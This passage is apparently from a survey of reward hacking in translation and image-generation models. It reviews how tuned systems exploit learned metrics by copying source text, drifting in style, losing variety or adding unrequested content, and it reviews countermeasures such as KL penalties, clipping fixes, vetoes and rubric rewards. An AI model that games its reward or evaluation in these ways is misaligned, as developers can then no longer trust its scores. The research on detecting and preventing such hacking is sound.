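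This check rewarded copying, because a word copied from the source matches itself very well. Models could therefore learn to mix the two languages, and the language detector often missed it. Liu and colleagues added a second detector to find the foreign passages and mask them before computing coverage. Models trained on the complete reward outperformed a strong earlier model of the same size across 1,414 language combinations.

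Not every reference-free metric rewards copying. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such metric, CometKiwi-XL, gave 0.23 to copied source texts and 0.55 to human translations.

### Good translations with inflated scores

Most translation systems that use metrics don't produce anything as obviously wrong as a hotel review. Their translations are often good, but the scores overstate their quality. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 translations of each text with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used a metric to pick one. For metrics that need a reference, they compared each candidate with all the others and chose the one with the best average score.

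Picking translations with MetricX also raised the average score on XCOMET-XXL, a different metric, from 82.3 to 85.5. But in a human evaluation of six language pairs, with 400 passages each, translations picked by a single metric were no better than Gemini's default output. Some earlier studies had found that people preferred translations picked this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest the metrics may favour fluent but inaccurate candidates, a weakness that SOME has in an extreme form.

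Picking the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics did produce translations that people found significantly better than the default. Rank averaging gave only partial protection against Goto and colleagues' adversarial systems. It probably worked better here because all 128 candidates came from an ordinary translation model and none was designed to fool a metric.

The XCOMET-XXL result also shows why a second metric is a poor check on the first. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found that picking translations with one metric also inflates the scores of related metrics, probably because developers train them on similar data. Their proposed correction uses systems the metric hasn't influenced to learn how its scores normally relate to those of other metrics, then predicts the scores it would have given without the influence. On translations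 with human ratings, the corrected scores ranked systems more accurately than the uncorrected ones for most language pairs.

The clearest recent example comes from WMT25, the 2025 edition of an annual translation competition. The organisers first ranked the systems by an average of five metrics, two of them language-model judges. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), they warned that some entrants had optimised for these metrics. Human evaluators then assessed 16 language pairs, 14 of which had been ranked with learned metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in all 14 by the metrics, but human evaluators placed it in a tie for first in two.

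| Translation from English into | Shy's place by metrics | Shy's place by people | Shy's human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Ukrainian | 1 | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The human scores run from 0 to 100, and a range of places means the differences weren't statistically significant. The human ranking also includes a human translation, except for Italian.

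Kocmi and colleagues think Shy's training may explain the discrepancy. Its developers used reinforcement learning with two rewards, a larger version of one of the five metrics and a language-model judge of the same type as two others. Averaging five metrics gives little protection if a system has trained on scorers similar to three of them. Several other systems that used metrics in training or selection also ranked lower with human judges than on the metrics.

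Shy is still a good system. Among the entrants limited to 20 billion parameters and public data, it won in 10 language pairs. Optimising for the metrics may well have improved it, but the results can't show by how much, because the competition didn't include a version without that training.

The very low score for Egyptian Arabic has a partly different cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and metrics that aren't given the target variety would probably not detect this. Human evaluators gave GPT-4.1, which ranked below Shy on the metrics, a score of 77.0.

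Some developers have stopped relying on the older learned metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead. This change may help only for a while, since Shy's developers had already used a language-model judge as a reward.

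## Keeping the tuned image generator close to the original

Most of the failures described so far appeared after optimisation had moved a generator's outputs far from the base model's. A common precaution is to penalise this movement by training the generator to maximise the mean score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The tilted distribution maximises this objective when β = 1/λ, so a large β means weak optimisation pressure. According to *Flow-DPPO* (2026), the penalty discourages reward hacking and helps the generator keep the abilities it had before fine-tuning.

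### Measuring drift step by step

As with DDPO, the probability of a finished picture is impractical to calculate, so training programs compare whole paths through the noise, one denoising step at a time. At each step, the tuned generator and the base model each draw the next image from a bell curve. The two curves have the same standard deviation σ but different centres, μ and μ₀, and the KL divergence between them is

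‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²).

The program adds up these values over the steps. It needs the base model's prediction at every step, which makes training slower.

*PRDP* proves that this total is never smaller than the divergence between the finished pictures. The total equals that divergence plus the average divergence between paths to the same picture, which can't be negative. A generator is therefore penalised even for reaching the same pictures by a different route.

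Stable Diffusion 3.5 and many other recent generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Such a model predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image, and normally adds no randomness after the start, so there are no bell curves to compare. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at each step and adjusts the movement so that the images at every stage have the same distribution as they would without the added noise. The divergence at each step is then the squared difference between the tuned and original models' velocities, multiplied by a factor known in advance.

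Values of β are hard to compare between experiments. *PRDP* uses 0.00003 with HPSv2, whose scores differ by hundredths, and 10 with the LAION predictor, whose scores differ by whole points. Its published code also averages over the 50 denoising steps instead of summing over them, so its β of 10 corresponds to 0.2 or less in code that sums over them.

No value of β corrects the scorer's errors. In the example with three kinds of picture, optimisation multiplies the odds of a freak rather than a good picture by about 20 when β is 1 and by 1.35 when β is 10. A stronger penalty brings that factor closer to 1, but it stays above 1, so the generator still moves towards the freaks.

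### The 45 animals with a penalty

*PRDP* repeated the experiment with 45 animal names and the LAION predictor, training Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 250 rounds of 512 pictures. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, led the model to produce similar pictures regardless of the prompt. PRDP with β = 0.1 failed in the same way and reached an even higher score. With β = 10, the model drew the right animals and still clearly improved on the base model's aesthetic score.

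The contrast between the two values of β is better evidence than the contrast with DDPO, because PRDP is a different algorithm. It generates pairs of pictures for the same prompt and trains the generator to satisfy

log [p(path 1)/p₀(path 1)] − log [p(path 2)/p₀(path 2)] = (s(x₁) − s(x₂))/β.

Here p is a path's probability under the tuned generator and p₀ is its probability under the base model. A generator that satisfies this condition for every pair has learned the tilted distribution, which already includes the penalty.

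The warning sign in this experiment was that scores from HPSv2 and PickScore rose as β increased. Both are learned scorers that take the prompt into account, and neither played a part in the training. The fault was so obvious that looking at a few pictures would have been enough to notice it.

A drop in the training score itself points to a problem other than reward hacking. When *PRDP* trained generators on more than 100,000 prompts with HPSv2 as the reward, DDPO's pictures became irrelevant or turned into noise, and their mean HPSv2 score on training prompts was 0.246, below the base model's 0.269. This probably happened because each prompt came up only about five times, too few to estimate its average score.

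### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, PickScore and the accuracy of written text in the picture, running each reward with and without a KL penalty. The base model scored 0.63 on GenEval, 21.72 on PickScore and 0.59 on text accuracy. The other columns show scores on a separate set of varied prompts.

| Reward | β | Reward score | LAION aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
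|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | 0 | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | 0.04 | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text | 0 | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text | 0.04 | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | 0 | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | 0.01 | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

With GenEval and text, the penalty prevented most of the damage and barely reduced the reward. With PickScore, every measure in the table improved even without a penalty, but the generator then produced only one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty preserved variety, which a scorer that rates one picture at a time can't measure.

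Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty isn't equivalent to stopping training early, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the two had similar effects in language models. The GenEval rows support Liu and colleagues' conclusion, since the penalised and unpenalised generators have equal rewards but very different picture quality. A stricter test would compare the penalised generator with the unpenalised one as it was when its reward first reached 0.95.

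The penalised runs took longer to reach the same reward, and some prompts still occasionally led to reward hacking. A light penalty doesn't always slow training, though. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) repeated the GenEval comparison on a related type of generator with β = 0.01. The versions with and without the penalty progressed similarly, and both reached 0.93 after 3,300 steps. The penalty also improved most of the other scores.

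Liu and colleagues set β by monitoring the divergence, aiming to keep it small and nearly constant. The divergence doesn't depend on a learned scorer, but it measures only how far the generator has moved from the original. They used the learned scorers in the table and looked at the pictures to judge whether that movement had done harm.

### Undoing some of the tuning afterwards

Finding a good value for β, the strength of the penalty, usually means training several generators. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *DeRaDiff* that training SDXL takes about 336 GPU-hours per value. They propose training once and adjusting β while generating pictures.

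Their method runs the base model and the tuned generator side by side. At each denoising step, it uses a weighted average of their predictions,

(1 − w) · μ₀ + w · μ.

This imitates a generator trained with a penalty of β/w, because the tuned generator's probabilities contain the factor exp(s/β), and raising that factor to the power w gives exp(ws/β). The argument is exact for the probabilities of finished pictures but only approximate when applied step by step. The method takes two model runs per step, while Clark and colleagues' scaling of the LoRA weights moves part of the way back to the original generator with only one.

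Manujith and colleagues used the image version of DPO to fine-tune SDXL on people's choices from Pick-a-Pic. They describe the generators trained at β = 250, 500 and 750 as severely, moderately and mildly reward-hacked, and use one trained at β = 2,000 as a healthy reference.

They measured the damage by the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features. If m₁ and m₂ are the average features of two sets of pictures, and C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, then

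FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the average picture, and the second compares how the pictures vary. A shift towards harsh contrast or vivid colour raises FID, and so does a loss of variety. The table gives each generator's distance from the reference on 1,000 prompts, with the weights calculated from the values of β.

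| Trained at | FID before | Weight w on the tuned generator | FID after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 250 | 72.98 | 0.125 | 50.71 | 30.5% |
| β = 500 | 61.61 | 0.25 | 47.13 | 23.5% |
| β = 750 | 50.04 | 0.375 | 48.43 | 3.2% |

The method brought the worst generator to about the same distance from the reference as the mildest. But at w = 0.125, seven-eighths of every prediction comes from the original SDXL, and the table doesn't include SDXL itself. If the untuned model also has an FID of about 50 from the reference, the method may have removed most of the tuning along with the damage. The table also lacks the FID between two sets of pictures from the reference generator. With only 1,000 pictures per set, that FID would be well above zero, so the repaired generators could be closer to the reference than their FIDs of 47 to 51 suggest.

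Inception, the network FID uses, wasn't trained on quality ratings, so FID isn't a learned scorer in the sense used here. But it measures distance from a reference the developer chose, so someone still has to decide that β = 2,000 is a sound setting. The average PickScore supports that decision. It was 0.2273 at β = 500 and between 0.2308 and 0.2314 at every value tested from 1,000 to 10,000. PickScore was trained on the same collection of choices as the generator, so its fall at β = 500 suggests that training had gone too far even by the preferences it was meant to fit.

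The method can show roughly where quality drops sharply as β changes, but it can't reliably rank the β values above that point, which limits its use for finding the best one. When it imitated generators with a stronger penalty than its own, its mean PickScore was off by an average of 0.00036. That is only 0.15% of the score, but more than half the range between the best and worst of those generators.

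### A penalty for suspicious pictures only

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that only pictures with misleadingly high scores need a penalty. If every picture is penalised, the penalty grows as the generator improves and moves away from the base model, until it outweighs the reward. Penalising every picture also discourages useful abilities that the base model lacks.

To find those pictures, they compare the reward with two other scorers, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. For each picture, they calculate

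suspicion = share of the batch it beats on the reward − average share it beats on the other two.

If a picture ranks above 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but above only 20% on the LAION predictor and 30% on ImageReward, its suspicion score is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, 0.25, which gives 0.70. The KL penalty applies only to the most suspicious pictures, about 10% of each batch.

GARDO also replaces the reference model during training. Whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps, the current generator becomes the new reference. The penalty then no longer limits the total distance from the original. For bell curves of equal width, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between their centres, so ten equal moves in the same direction produce 100 times the divergence of one.

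The third part of GARDO rewards variety. DINOv3, a general image model, turns each of the 24 pictures for a prompt into an embedding, and the program measures the distance from each embedding to its nearest neighbour. If a picture scores above the group's average, the program multiplies its advantage (the amount by which it beats that average) by this distance. Pictures below the average don't get this bonus, so the generator isn't rewarded for making bad pictures that are unusual.

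He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps.

| Method | GenEval | LAION aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Same penalty for all, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
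| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as quickly as the unpenalised generator and avoided most of the damage. HPSv3 is the fairest check on quality, because GARDO uses the LAION predictor and ImageReward to help choose which pictures to penalise. On HPSv3, GARDO still ended slightly below the base model, while the uniform penalty ended above it. The variety score is also a lenient test of GARDO, because it uses the same kind of distance between embeddings as the reward.

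The uniform penalty's lower GenEval score may mostly reflect slower training, since Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with β = 0.04 after training for longer. The two values of β also aren't equivalent, because GRPO normally divides differences in reward by the standard deviation within the group, and He and colleagues skip this step. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most about a half, so skipping the division makes the reward smaller relative to the penalty.

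Skipping the division also reduced reward hacking without any KL penalty, because tiny differences in reward no longer led to large updates. In the text experiment, this raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32, still well below the base model's 9.70.

A counting experiment gives the best evidence that a penalty can block useful change. He and colleagues trained generators to draw one to nine objects, then tested them on ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, a generator trained with β = 0.04 succeeded 9% of the time, one trained without a penalty 28%, and one trained with GARDO 38%. A lighter uniform penalty (β = 0.01) reached 27%, nearly matching the unpenalised generator, but it scored lower than that generator on the counts used in training (0.56 against 0.77).

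GARDO strengthens the penalty when learned scorers give conflicting scores, so it doesn't apply the penalty to a picture if the reward, the LAION predictor and ImageReward all overrate the same fault. Longer training also seems to allow some drift. In the text experiment, accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and variety from 21.60 to 21.03.

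### Repairing the limit on each update

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains that, besides the KL penalty, GRPO uses clipping, which limits how much one round of training can change the probability of a denoising step. Let r be the step's new probability divided by its old one. If the picture scored above average, the update stops raising the step's probability once r exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. If the picture scored below average, the update stops lowering the probability once r falls below 1 − ε. Clipping doesn't take the base model into account, so the generator can still move far from it over many small rounds.

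Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that half of this safeguard doesn't work in flow-matching models. If training moves the centre of the bell curve by Δ, then

log r = −‖Δ‖²/(2σ²) − (Δ · z)/σ,

where z is the random noise that the sampler drew, with the sign of Δ chosen to match. The first term is always negative, so r is typically below 1 and rarely reaches the upper limit. In their measurements, none of the updates hit that limit, while many hit the lower one at the last denoising step. Training could therefore push towards high-scoring pictures without restraint.

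GRPO-Guard removes the first term and rescales the second, so the limits work in both directions and at every step. It also evens out the size of the updates, reducing the variation between steps from about 20-fold to about 2.5-fold. Wang and colleagues compared it with ordinary clipping, using no KL penalty in either case. Their quality score averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with the base model set to 1.

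| Generator and reward | Reward, ordinary | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, ordinary | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Quality was higher in every pair at almost the same reward. People also clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's pictures when they compared 100 pairs each for GenEval and text. But Stable Diffusion's quality still fell by 11% when it trained on GenEval, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove hacking caused by the reward model's own errors.

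The two safeguards can work together. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* reports a further test on text, in which adding a KL penalty of 0.04 to ordinary Flow-GRPO slowed training considerably. When both methods used this penalty, GRPO-Guard consistently did better.

The share of updates clipped at each limit is a useful warning sign, and measuring it requires no learned scorer. If no updates reach the upper limit, clipping isn't restraining the push towards high scores. Similar shares at both limits don't guarantee good pictures, however, because a generator can still learn to exploit a scorer's errors through small updates.

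### Deciding when to stop

Early stopping is the simplest way to limit drift. The developer saves copies of the generator during training and keeps one from before the pictures deteriorated. Black and colleagues judged this point by eye. Early stopping needs no extra computation during training, but Wang and colleagues warn that it may end training before the generator has learned all it could.

It also needs an independent measure of quality. In their GenEval and text runs, Wang and colleagues monitored quality with PickScore, a learned scorer that wasn't part of the reward. PickScore can't be an independent check when it is the reward, and their combined quality score was not a reliable check either in that case. With ordinary clipping, the combined score rose by 16% even though the generator was drawing nearly the same face for every random seed and distorting people's bodies.

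Comparing several pictures for the same prompt would reveal the repeated faces. In the unpenalised GenEval run, the variety measure used by He and colleagues fell from 21.84 to 15.60, a drop large enough to serve as a warning. The measure relies on a learned image model, but that model wasn't trained to predict what people like. The measure wouldn't detect the distorted bodies, because they can differ from one another.

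Having people compare pictures from successive saved copies is still the most dependable way to detect faults like those. A small number of comparisons reveals only clear differences. If people had no real preference, one side would win between 40 and 60 of 100 comparisons about 96% of the time, so a slow decline could go unnoticed from one copy to the next. Comparing each copy with the base model as well would make a gradual decline easier to see.

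## Adding explicit checks to an image generator's reward

A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the base model, whether it improves or spoils the pictures. Developers can also change the reward itself so that pictures with known faults no longer earn high scores, as ArtifactReward does for malformed objects. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) take this approach much further in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Arena Intelligence, which runs a public leaderboard where people compare pictures from two unnamed models.

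They first trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, on a preference scorer alone. The scorer had been trained on about 5 million votes from the leaderboard. The best version of the tuned generator won only 50.7% of comparisons with the base model, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its pictures stayed attractive but left out more and more of what the prompts described.

### Presence, absence and a veto

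To counter this, Ban and colleagues added a faithfulness reward. A language model breaks each prompt into an average of 18 yes-or-no questions. For a colouring page with tiny skulls, these include "Are there skulls in the image?" and "Are the skulls tiny?" If there are no skulls, the second question also counts as a "no". During training, the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers.

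A reward for preference and faithfulness can encourage clutter. When a prompt asked for toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a generator trained on this reward added a solid wooden horse. A constraint reward therefore checks for things that should be absent, such as prominent objects that the prompt didn't request. It applies only when a classifier labels the prompt strict, as with "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". "Cat in red moccasins" is not strict because it leaves the setting open, so extra scenery is acceptable. About 31% of the training prompts were strict.

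The program standardises each reward by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. The total is

preference + faithfulness + g · constraint,

where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others. Checks for reward hacking enter as a veto on the preference term. If z is the standardised preference score and v is 1 when a check finds a fault, the term becomes

z − v · max(z, 0).

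Suppose a picture with garbled lettering has a preference score of 2 and a clean one has 0.5. A bonus of 1 for passing the check would raise the clean picture only to 1.5, so the garbled one would still score higher. The veto cuts the garbled picture's score to 0, so the clean one scores higher. Passing the check adds nothing to a picture's score, so the generator can't earn reward just by learning to pass.

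### Garbled text and drifting style

Ban and colleagues wrote these checks after training a version without them and examining 205 of its failures. The generator repeatedly added meaningless lettering to pictures that needed no text, for example on a napkin. It also repeatedly gave illustrations a cinematic, photographic look, even when the prompt named the storybook style of Elsa Beskow.

The judge checks each picture for garbled lettering on its own, because this flaw is visible without a comparison. It checks for the change in style only if the prompt specifies a non-photographic style. For this check, it compares the new picture with one that the frozen base model made for the same prompt and picks the more photorealistic one. It judges each pair in both orders to reduce any bias towards the first or second picture.

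A single picture doesn't show how far the generator has drifted, so a check for drift needs the base model's picture for comparison. Suppose that, on a scale of photorealism from 0 to 10, the base model's pencil sketches score 1 and its detailed oil paintings score 6, and that training adds 2 to both. A cut-off low enough to reject the drifted sketch, at 3, would also reject the base model's oil painting, at 6. Comparing each picture with the base model's detects the increase in both styles. Unlike a KL penalty, this comparison also leaves the generator free to change in other ways.

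The comparison is rough because the base model's own pictures vary. If the base model generated two pictures for the same prompt, the second would be more photorealistic than the first about half the time, ignoring ties. The check will therefore reject some pictures that haven't drifted.

### What the checks contributed

The table gives percentage win rates against the untuned FLUX.2-dev, as judged by Gemini. The last column uses 791 prompts from a separate benchmark.

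| Reward | Arena's scorer | PickScore | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| With constraints on every prompt | 60.5 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| With constraints on strict prompts | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| With vetoes as well | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| With bonuses instead of vetoes | 52.6 | 41.9 | 46.7 |
| Average of the weights with and without vetoes | 66.0 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

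The faithfulness reward brought a clear improvement. Constraints helped only when limited to strict prompts, and their benefit was small with PickScore and on the separate prompts. Vetoes worked far better than bonuses, but adding them didn't raise the win rate. The version with vetoes had 234 clear losses to the base model, while the version without them had 204. Clean text did account for 9% of its wins, compared with 3% without vetoes. Ban and colleagues don't report how often garbled text or photographic drift still occurred, which would be the most direct test of the checks.

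Averaging the weights of the two versions gave the best results. Averaging two checkpoints from the vetoed run reached only 64.4% with Arena's scorer and 56.1% with PickScore, so the gain seems to come from combining different rewards. Differences of a point or two mean little, because each run used one random seed and each version's score is the best of five checkpoints, chosen by the same judge on the main prompts.

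Leaderboard voters also preferred the tuned generators. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 without vetoes and to 1,202 after the averaging. The total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the base model. The last 12 points are within the margin of error, and people didn't rate the preference-only or vetoed versions, so the votes are stronger evidence for the whole recipe than for the vetoes.

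Ban and colleagues trained Ideogram 4, a second generator, without vetoes because they saw no clear reward hacking in it. It rose from 1,204 to 1,224, but it needed an extra reward for correct lettering, which training otherwise damaged.

### A chef's hat and a snowball

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, replace the preference scorer entirely with about 20 written rules. A language model looks at pairs of pictures that people have compared and proposes rules that might explain their choices. A vision-language model then gives the probability pⱼ that a picture satisfies each rule, and the reward is

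Σ wⱼ pⱼ.

The program finds the weights wⱼ by fitting the same Bradley–Terry model as a preference scorer, with a penalty on weight size that sets many of them to zero. It keeps the rules with the largest positive weights, finds pairs they still misrank, and requests new rules to explain those pairs. Ten rounds of this need only 256 pairs.

Kao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium added a person to the scene. HPSv3 still scored the picture highly, presumably because the person's appeal outweighed the poorer match to the prompt. Separate rules revealed the problem, since the picture did well on surface quality but badly on prompt details and structure. The generator trained on the rules kept the requested objects and their arrangement.

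However, adding up the weighted rules brings back the same trade-off. In the published set learned from HPSv3's pairs, a rule about sophisticated lighting has a weight of 1.52, while three rules about including the requested objects have a combined weight of 0.62. Under another rule, with a weight of 0.76, the judge should put "compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy" when the picture is much more attractive. Such priorities are easy to find in written rules, but someone still has to read the rules and correct them.

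Training on the rules improved the generator. On short prompts from TIIF, a test of how well pictures follow instructions, the base model scored 65.3, the generator trained on HPSv3 scored 68.8 and the one trained on rules scored 71.6. On UniGenBench++, a similar test, the base model scored 61.0, the HPSv3-trained generator 58.8 and the rule-trained one 62.7. Thirty graduate students also chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. They picked the rule-trained generator's picture 44.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. Kao and colleagues don't give the shares of the other three, so the rule-trained generator's lead over the one trained on a preference scorer is unknown.

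### Unreachable targets and weak scorers

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer a different account of what causes hacking. They point out that many methods minimise

C − Σ wₖ sₖ(x),

where the sₖ are the scorers and the target C is the same for every prompt. Good pictures can reach a higher score for some prompts than for others. If C lies above a prompt's ceiling, training keeps pushing after good pictures have reached their limit, and only pictures that exploit the scorer can go higher. C itself can't be the cause, because a constant has no effect on the gradient. The real problem is that this kind of training never stops rewarding a higher score.

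The method provides a stopping point. Before training, the base model draws 50 pictures for each prompt. The program keeps the Pareto frontier, the pictures that no other picture beats on one scorer without losing on another. It then uses optimal transport to match new pictures to the frontier in the way that minimises the total squared distance between their scores, and training reduces that distance. Later in training, the frontier comes from new pictures, so the target can rise.

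Ba and colleagues also blame scorers that predict people's choices poorly. They started with CLIP, HPSv2 and two stronger scorers of their own, ICT and HP. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checked for known flaws, such as vertical stripes from HPSv2 or pixelated textures from CLIP. If it found any, the program dropped the scorer linked to them and returned to an earlier checkpoint. The program dropped HPSv2 at step 200 and CLIP at step 600.

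The results support the second explanation better than the first. With prompt-specific targets but no optimal transport, 28% to 30% of pictures scored higher than the base model's on both ICT and HP, about the same as with the best weighted sum of scorers. Training on HP alone reached 36%, and the full method reached 48%. Adding the GPT-4o checks to the fixed frontiers raised the share of pictures that improved on all four scorers from 7% to 15%. People preferred the full method's pictures to the base model's in 76% of comparisons, and to those from training on HP alone in 61%.

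Identifying which scorer caused a particular collapse is harder. For one prompt, experts attributed the hacking they saw from step 200 to HPSv2. Exploiting HPSv2 should have raised its average score, but that score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.245 at step 300, while ICT's rose from 0.784 to 0.873. The KL divergence between score distributions couldn't be used to identify the cause either, because it jumped for all four scorers at once.

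### Faults that nobody has listed

Explicit checks cover only faults someone has already noticed, which is the main objection to them. Ban and colleagues wrote theirs after one audit, and GPT-4o had a list of each scorer's known failures. Kao and colleagues partly automate the search by deriving new rules from wrongly ranked pairs, but those pairs come from existing collections rather than from the generator being trained. None of the published rules learned from HPSv3's pairs covers unrequested additions, the fault in the snowball picture. Repeating the audit after each round of training would find more faults but require more human work.

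The judge is also a learned model, so a generator can exploit its errors. Ban and colleagues use Qwen3.6-27B for every check and a fine-tuned version of the same model as their preference scorer, so the two may miss the same faults. They argue that a veto gives the generator nothing new to exploit, because a faulty picture that passes the check receives only the preference reward it would have had without the check.

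That reply doesn't apply to the faithfulness and constraint rewards, which do give higher scores for "yes" answers. When Ban and colleagues trained on faithfulness alone, the generator won only 36.6% of comparisons with the base model. Its pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style.

### Subtracting a scorer's bias

A developer can also remove some biases without listing them. Shen, Li and colleagues at Tencent do this with a method called SRPO, which they describe in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025). As before, take a preference score to be a(x), for the picture's looks, plus m(x, c), for its match to the prompt. SRPO scores the same picture with two versions of the prompt, for example one starting "Realistic photo" and one starting "CG Render", and subtracts:

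s(x, photo) − s(x, render) = m(x, photo) − m(x, render).

As in TextNorm, a(x) cancels, which removes any general preference for a colour, such as the reddish tones that Shen and colleagues found HPSv2 favours. Much of the reward for drawing the right subject also cancels, because both prompts ask for it. A weighted version, k · s(x, photo) − (k − 1) · s(x, render), keeps that reward but also keeps a(x).

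An aesthetic predictor has no prompt to vary, so SRPO adds a little noise to the picture and subtracts the noisy version's score from the original's. A colour cast is present in both versions, so its effect should mostly cancel. Shen and colleagues show pictures in which this reduced hacking, but give no measurements.

The evidence is stronger for the version with two prompts. Trained annotators rated pictures that FLUX.1-dev generated for 500 prompts, before and after training with HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2. The share rated excellent for realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%, and the share rated excellent overall rose from 5.3% to 29.4%. With the ordinary HPSv2.1 score and a similar training method, the shares fell to 5.9% and 3.9%, even though the average HPSv2.1 score rose. With SRPO, the average stayed at the base model's level, so it did not reflect the improvement that annotators saw. The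 GenEval score fell slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665.

Subtraction can't remove a bias that depends on the added words. It also requires words that the scorer has learned. For example, "cyberpunk" was rare in HPSv2's training data, and using it led to grid-like artifacts.

### Scoring a whole batch

SRPO still scores one picture at a time, so it can't directly penalise a generator for making the same picture repeatedly. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead base the reward on FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Suppose pictures differ in only one feature, with a standard deviation of 1 among the real ones, and the generator always draws the average picture. Even if no single picture is flawed, FID is then 1, whereas it would be 0 if the generated pictures varied as the real ones do.

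FID usually needs about 50,000 pictures and gives one score for the whole set, which reveals little about which pictures helped. Li and colleagues start with 5,000 pictures from the generator, replace 50 with new ones of the same classes, and recalculate FID. All 50 new pictures get the same reward, which is higher when FID is lower. They repeat this with other groups of 50 and train on the best quarter. Every ten steps, they regenerate the 5,000 pictures.

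They tested this on SiT, a generator that draws a given class of object, such as a balloon or a panda. After 450 steps, FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77. Training the same generator on ImageReward, which scores each picture separately, raised FID to 34.26 and produced pictures that looked very alike, with strange rainbow patterns. That comparison favours the new method because FID was its reward, but the new method also lowered a similar distance based on DINOv2, an image model not used in training, from 230 to 165.

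The generated pictures stayed about as varied as before. Of two measures of how much of the real pictures' variety the generator covers, recall fell from 0.753 to 0.726 and coverage rose from 0.870 to 0.895. Li and colleagues report no human ratings.

This reward can be over-optimised too. With the 50 denoising steps used in training, FID was lowest after 100 training steps and then began to rise. With the 250 denoising steps used for the final pictures, it was lowest after 450 training steps. Li and colleagues think the generator had adapted to the 50-step process.

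The method also needs a set of real pictures with the right content and variety. ImageNet provides such a set for each class, but no ready-made set exists for a generator that accepts any prompt. Li and colleagues leave that problem open.
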